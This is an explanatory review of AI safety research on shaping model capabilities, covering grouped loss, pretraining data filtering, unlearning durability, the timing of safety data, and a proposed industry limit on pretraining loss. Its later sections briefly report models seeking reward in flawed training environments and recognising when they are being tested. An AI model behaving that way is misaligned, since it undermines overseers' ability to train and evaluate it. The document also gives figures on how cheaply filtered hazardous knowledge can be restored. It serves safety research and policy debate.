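A post on the Alignment Forum, *Grouped Loss may disfavor discontinuous capabilities*, suggests sorting training examples into groups by the capability they need. Arithmetic problems might form one group and poems another. The model then trains on

L = Σ ℓ_g²

where ℓ_g is the average loss on group g. Squaring makes the worst group count the most, so the model has little reason to perfect its poetry while it still can't multiply. The author hopes that skills would then improve at similar rates, and that a test of one skill would indicate how good the model is at others.

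The gradient shows how this changes training:

∇L = Σ 2ℓ_g ∇ℓ_g

Each group's gradient is multiplied by twice that group's loss. A group's weight therefore falls as the model improves on it, which might slow a sudden gain once it is under way. LogFloor works on a similar principle, giving more data to whichever skill is furthest behind.

Because ℓ_g is an average, the formula also changes the effective data mixture. If two groups have the same loss, one that supplies a ten-thousandth of the tokens counts as much as one that supplies half. Grouped loss could therefore lift rare skills over their mixing thresholds, which could make a rare but dangerous skill appear earlier.

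The weights can also be badly wrong when some groups have more room to improve than others, for example when one group is text that is mostly unpredictable and another is problems the model could learn to solve.

| | Unpredictable text | Learnable problems |
|---|---|---|
| Current loss | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| Lowest possible loss | 2.9 | 0.2 |
| Possible improvement | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Weight under grouped loss | 6 | 2 |
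| Weight if the lowest possible loss is subtracted before squaring | 0.2 | 1.6 |

The unpredictable text gets three times the weight of the problems, although its loss can fall only an eighth as much. If the model has limited capacity, training would even raise its loss on the problems by 0.02 to lower its loss on the unpredictable text by 0.01. Subtracting the lowest possible loss would solve this, but nobody knows that value for ordinary text.

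For the same reason, the choice of groups matters more than the post suggests. The post argues that the groups can safely change during training, because every version of the loss is zero once any one of them is. A model of ordinary text never reaches zero loss, so different groups would produce finished models with different strengths.

The author also points out that choosing the groups by hand would require developers to foresee the capabilities they are worried about. The post therefore suggests finding groups automatically. The developer computes a separate gradient for each example in a sample, clusters examples with similar gradients, and takes a training step using the grouped loss for those clusters. If the same small parameter change would improve the model on many examples, those examples probably depend on the same part of the network.

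The proposal offers no principled way to choose the number of clusters. If there are too many, each covers an extremely narrow task, and if there are too few, narrow abilities can still jump even though broad ones improve gradually. A variant avoids sharp boundaries by letting each example belong partly to several groups. It uses singular value decomposition, a standard matrix method, to find the directions of change that matter most. Both versions need a gradient for every sampled example, which takes a lot of compute and memory. For a model with a billion parameters, 1,000 uncompressed gradients at 32-bit precision would take up about 4 terabytes.

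Plateaus may be a more serious problem. Before a model starts building a circuit, the examples that need that circuit may not have similar gradients, so the method might find the group only once the jump has started. Giving the group more weight could also just make the jump happen earlier, as extra weight on repeated patterns did for induction heads.

Even if every group improved smoothly, a skill that combines several groups might not. The author expects a two-step task to improve only a little more sharply than either step, because its chance of success is the product of the two steps' chances. With ten steps, the product rises much more steeply, as it does for answers ten tokens long.

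The closest experiment to grouped loss is in *Loss in the Crowd*, a version of the work on hidden breakthroughs in language model training. It clusters examples whose losses change in similar ways during training, and on artificial arithmetic the clusters matched recognisable breakthroughs. This suggests that useful groups exist, but the method analyses training without altering it. To test grouped loss, researchers could train small models on several skills with and without it, then compare how steeply each skill improves and how well the finished models perform. After discussing the idea with a commenter, the post's author called grouped loss brittle and thought it might well reduce performance too much for developers to adopt it.

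### Removing a subject from the training data

Withholding a capability doesn't require controlling its timing, because a model that never sees text about a hazardous subject should not learn that subject. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this on models with 6.9 billion parameters, trained on 550 billion tokens with and without text on areas of biology that people could misuse.

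The first filter flagged any document with at least two terms from a long list. The strictest version removed every flagged document, about 8% of the documents in the main stage of pretraining and 9% in a shorter final stage. A milder version passed the flagged documents in the final stage to a small classifier, which kept the harmless ones and removed only about 5%. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

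They measured the effect with questions on harmless facts related to the hazardous ones. Always choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46% on the original multiple-choice test, so they dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone and made a version in which the model judged each answer separately. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their general knowledge and common sense showed no clear decline.

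The filtered models could still use hazardous information in a document supplied with the question, because filtering had removed the facts but not the ability to read and reason about them. Adding a safeguard that disrupts a model's processing of hazardous text helped prevent this, but no combination of safeguards held up against both supplied documents and further training. Teaching the models false information about the subject gave no convincing improvement over filtering alone.

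Removing whole documents also removes a lot of harmless text. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) tested removing individual tokens instead. It used medicine as a safe stand-in for a hazardous subject and aimed to preserve biology. For the same reduction in medical ability, removing tokens harmed biology less than removing documents. At 1.8 billion parameters, a model trained without the medical tokens predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation, compared with about 1/30 for document filtering. The token-filtered model scored close to chance on two medical exams, and its results outside medicine and biology didn't noticeably change.

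Rathi and Radford found that filtering medical tokens out of the training data made it easier to train a model to refuse medical questions. After refusal training, the model refused them twice as often as an ordinary model and still answered other questions. A model trained without medical documents learned the distinction badly and refused many ordinary requests too. The researchers suspect that a filtered model learns to refuse whatever looks unfamiliar. If so, filtering would not help a developer who wanted the model to refuse questions on one removed subject and answer questions on another. Consistent with this, filtered models were worse at telling neurology from infectious disease.

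*Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) proposes keeping hazardous knowledge in the model but tying it to a special marker token. During fine-tuning, the model sees hazardous answers only after the marker, and learns to refuse the same questions without it. Users get the version without the marker, and it can still answer harmless questions on closely related topics. Because the knowledge remains in the model, the method suits developers who control access to a model better than those who release its parameters.

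### Why filtering seems to work better in larger models

Experiments found that filtering made a bigger difference as models grew. Rathi and Radford saw this in language models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, saw it after removing viral proteins from the training data of models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters that learn from protein sequences. The opposite might have been expected, because mixing thresholds fall as models grow, so a large model might need only traces of a removed subject to learn it.

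The gap between filtered and unfiltered models of the same size can widen as the models get larger, even while the filtered models improve at the removed subject. One test of the protein models measured how well their predictions about mutations correlated with laboratory results. From the smallest model to the largest, the correlation for viral proteins rose by 0.196 without filtering and by 0.071 with it. For other proteins, it rose by about 0.23 in both cases. Filtering therefore prevented most, but not all, of the improvement on viral proteins.

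A developer who wants to keep an ability below some fixed level therefore has to test the large filtered model itself. Testing a small model, or finding a large gap between the filtered and unfiltered versions, isn't enough. The effect of filtering can also be uneven: most of the decline in the protein models came from a single family of viruses, the one that the unfiltered models predicted best.

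### The capability-overhang objection

A commenter on the grouped-loss post raised an objection that applies to any method of holding back a skill. If a developer changes the training data to produce a useful model that lacks some dangerous ability, the model might gain that ability quickly when someone else trains it on ordinary data. The developer would have created a capability overhang, an ability that a model doesn't show but could gain with little further training. The post's author replied that the altered training might instead leave the model far from gaining the ability.

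The commenter's example was a model that loses in-context learning because its developer evened out the training data. The experiments by Chan and colleagues support only part of this. Their models memorised because the data had few classes, not because the classes were equally common.

Direct evidence of an overhang exists for factual knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues report that their filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of further training on the removed subject, more than ten times what safeguards added after pretraining could withstand. Training on unrelated text didn't bring the knowledge back. But 300 million tokens is about 0.06% of what the models had trained on, and Maiwald and colleagues estimate that this much further training would cost less than $100. In their largest protein model, about $80 of computing time restored the lost performance,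 with a small decline on other proteins. These figures assume that the person already has suitable data and knows how to train a model, which may be the harder part.

The biography experiments help explain why restoring a withheld subject takes so little training. In those experiments, a model that already had the right circuit usually learned facts about new people more easily. A model trained on everything except one subject has presumably built most of the general circuits it needs and lacks only the facts. Mixing thresholds don't prevent restoration either, because someone who wants to restore the subject can make it most of the new training data.

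In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tried to make filtered-out knowledge harder to restore. They removed the most medical fifth of a web text collection, then interrupted ordinary pretraining every 50 steps for one step that made the model worse at predicting a selection of the removed documents. The table shows how much medical text each model later needed to match an unfiltered model's loss on such text. The unlearning method in the third column scrambles a finished model's internal representations of medicine.

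| Model size | Filtering only | Filtering, then unlearning | Filtering with suppression during pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million tokens | 0.17 million | 0.39 million |
| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.17 million | 0.47 million |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 0.16 million | 1.58 million |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 million | 0.15 million | 2.09 million |

In the largest model, suppression multiplied the amount of text needed by about 20, even though the researchers used a weaker setting at that size. But 2.09 million tokens is still only 0.01% of that model's pretraining. Matching the loss on medical text also did not mean recovering the whole subject. After about eight times that amount of training, the suppressed model was still worse on medical questions than the model with filtering alone.

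The results also show that a developer can't measure an overhang by testing the finished model, and has to train it further to find out how easily the missing capability returns. Before any further training, the largest unlearned model was worse on medical questions than the suppressed one. Its loss on the correct answers was 4.69 higher than an unfiltered model's, compared with 4.09 higher for the suppressed model. Yet it needed only a fourteenth as much text as the suppressed model to recover.

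The commenter's worry therefore seems justified for factual subjects in models that anyone can download. Filtering makes misuse harder than most alternatives do, but misuse still takes little effort for someone who has the data. Filtering is a stronger safeguard when only the developer can train the model. There is less evidence about general skills such as in-context learning. Researchers have prevented induction heads from forming by reweighting data, but a model that lacks a circuit may face a new plateau before it can build one, so recovering a general skill could take a very different amount of training than recovering factual knowledge.

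### Introducing safety data early or late

Developers can also add data that teaches a model how to handle harmful subjects. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested when to add it. They trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens, starting with text judged to be safe. After 0%, 20% or 60% of the run, they added harmful documents rewritten to explain the dangers, along with examples of refusing harmful requests. In some versions, they also marked harmful text with a special tag. They trained another model only on safe text.

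The best time to start depended on how the model produced its answers. Just after pretraining, models that started at 20% or 60% complied with the fewest harmful requests under ordinary sampling. The model trained only on safe text did worst, probably because it had never learned to respond to harmful material. After further training on mathematics problems, which can weaken a model's safety training, starting at about 20% worked best.

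Starting at 0% usually worked best with a method in which the model considers ten possible continuations at once and drops those that seem most likely to be followed by the tag for harmful text. The method depends on the model reliably associating the tag with harmful text, and a model can strengthen that association throughout training if it sees the tags from the beginning. Internal representations of safe and harmful text were also easiest to separate in models that had seen the tags from the start. However, even with this method, models that started at 20% or 60% were better at resisting prompts optimised to make them comply.

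An earlier start also means more safety data, so it's hard to tell whether timing or amount explains these results. The model that started at 0% trained on the modified mixture for all 600 billion tokens, and the one that started at 60% for 240 billion. Sam and colleagues conclude that timing matters in its own right because more of this data didn't consistently make models safer. That doesn't follow, because a medium amount could be better than a small or large one. To separate the two, they would need to hold the amount fixed and change only the start. The reported variation for ordinary sampling also comes from repeated answers by the same models, so it doesn't show how much the results would change if the researchers repeated pretraining.

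Glarou and Jaggi came closer to such a test. They started suppression after 0%, 20% or 60% of pretraining, kept the number of suppression steps the same, and adjusted the strength of those steps so that the models had similar losses on general text. The table shows how much medical text each model needed to recover, as a multiple of the amount needed after filtering alone.

| Model size | Start at 0% | Start at 20% | Start at 60% |
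|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 3.1 | 3.0 | 3.7 |
| 224 million | 4.1 | 6.1 | 6.8 |
| 521 million | 13.5 | not reported | 16.0 |

Starting at 60% gave the most durable suppression at every size, but damaged biology more than starting at 0% did. Later starts put the suppression steps closer together, but using the same spacing from the beginning didn't reproduce the benefit. Glarou and Jaggi suggest that a model early in training hasn't yet separated medicine from related subjects, so suppressing one disrupts the others.

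They also argue that larger models are ready for suppression earlier in training, but the evidence is mixed. An early start kept 83% of the late start's benefit in the smallest model, 60% in the middle one and 85% in the largest, so the share didn't rise steadily with model size. Each model also comes from a single pretraining run.

### A shared limit on loss

Filtering and hand-made loss groups work only for subjects that someone has identified as dangerous. Pachocki's essay, *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposes a limit that would also apply to abilities nobody has foreseen. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so log-perplexity is another name for the loss. OpenAI measures the loss on a sample of its internal code that it keeps out of training.

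The table lists the levels that Pachocki links to new abilities. The middle column shows each level as the geometric mean of the probabilities a model gives to the correct next token, assuming natural logarithms.

| Log-perplexity | Probability of the correct token | Abilities that Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
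| Below 0.80 | Above 45% | Transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% | Unknown, but probably transformative |

OpenAI had been giving its models open problems for more than a year when the model at about 0.76 began to solve them one after another. Pachocki thinks research on pretraining could speed up just as suddenly, perhaps as soon as 2027, and faster than research on monitoring. The essay therefore proposes that developers set a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and agree on what they must achieve before anyone exceeds it. One possible condition is a successor to current methods of monitoring models' written reasoning. Developers would also agree on how to test such models by the time they are first used. Pachocki did not propose a value or date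 for the first limit, PYMNTS reports.

A limit on how low a model's loss can fall would delay abilities that nobody has identified, but developers could not use it to choose which ones. If three such abilities emerge at losses of 0.74, 0.71 and 0.66, a limit of 0.72 would allow the first and hold back the other two, whether they are useful or dangerous. The limit would not stop the first ability if it were dangerous, and once developers lifted the limit, the second could appear as abruptly as it would have without the limit.

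The link that Du and colleagues found between loss and ability gives this idea some support, but their models had the same data, tokens and architecture, which competing developers' models won't. Models trained on different data can have almost the same loss and quite different abilities. In Glarou and Jaggi's largest model, filtering the data slightly improved the loss on general text but made the model much worse at medicine.

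### Weaknesses of a loss limit

The first of four weaknesses Pachocki acknowledges is that developers use different test sets and training data, which makes their numbers hard to compare. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, thezvi, Microsoft has reported a loss of 0.819 for one of its models using OpenAI's test set and tokenizer. Most companies can't do this because they don't have access to OpenAI's code. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, suggested reporting the loss per byte of text, which removes the dependence on the tokenizer, and said developers would also need new shared test sets. Even OpenAI's figures may not be fully comparable with each other, because it changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and the published graph may not correct for that.

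Another weakness is that loss doesn't correspond to any task people care about. PYMNTS reports that Google DeepMind researchers similarly said a low score doesn't prove a model is accurate. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows mathematically that the more accurate of two models can have the worse perplexity. Suppose two models answer yes-or-no questions. One is right 90% of the time and gives its chosen answer a probability of 60%, for an average loss of 0.55. The other is right only 80% of the time but gives its chosen answer a probability of 80%, for an average loss of 0.50. This problem matters most for small differences between models, and less for a long downward trend like OpenAI's.

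Nobody knows the lowest possible loss. If it is 0.60 on OpenAI's test, going from 0.76 to 0.70 achieves 38% of the remaining possible reduction, but if it is 0.30, the same change achieves only 13%. Pachocki expects smaller reductions in loss to bring larger gains in ability as models approach that minimum, so a limit that looks cautious could be too loose.

The most serious of the four weaknesses is that the measure ignores everything after pretraining. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, focused on this in a reply on December 4, 2026, according to *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report by IT之家. Kaplan compared the losses of several OpenAI models with their scores on an index of general capability that Anthropic uses internally.

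| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 on pretraining loss would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was much more capable. o3's advantage comes largely from reinforcement learning, which can raise ability without changing the pretraining loss. Kaplan found that scores rose from 130 to 140 across three successive Claude models with almost no change in loss. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's pretraining loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and began to fall quickly only with GPT-5.3.

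Pachocki thinks that pretraining creates latent abilities and later training draws them out. If so, a limit on loss would still cap what reinforcement learning can achieve, but the table suggests that the cap could be far above what a model shows when pretraining ends. If reinforcement learning can also create new skills, as the Manufactoria experiment suggests, a limit on loss would restrict capabilities even less.

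Kaplan also warned that a limit could give developers a reason to manipulate the number it is based on. For example, a developer could keep its loss on a code test high by training on less code. A limit on pretraining alone would also encourage developers to use more reinforcement learning, where flawed environments can lead models to seek reward. According to IT之家, automated tests of recent Claude models found slightly less misaligned behaviour in those with larger-scale pretraining, although Kaplan cautioned that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. Pachocki expects this awareness to grow as the loss falls, making such tests less reliable.

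Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, called perplexity a natural metric to track and base limits on, and urged other companies to publish their figures. Mowshowitz agreed that they should, but doubted that lower loss had been shown to cause the jump in mathematics, since many other things improved at the same time. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* questions whether rivals and developers of open models would accept a shared cap. A developer that refused could reach the next set of abilities while the others waited.

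Kaplan would rather combine several measures, including testing models after all their training, testing directly whether they can evade monitoring, recording how much AI is speeding up AI research, and placing outside auditors inside the companies. Kaplan also proposed that developers wait before using a new model internally to build its successor. The delay would apply however the model gained its abilities, including through reinforcement learning.
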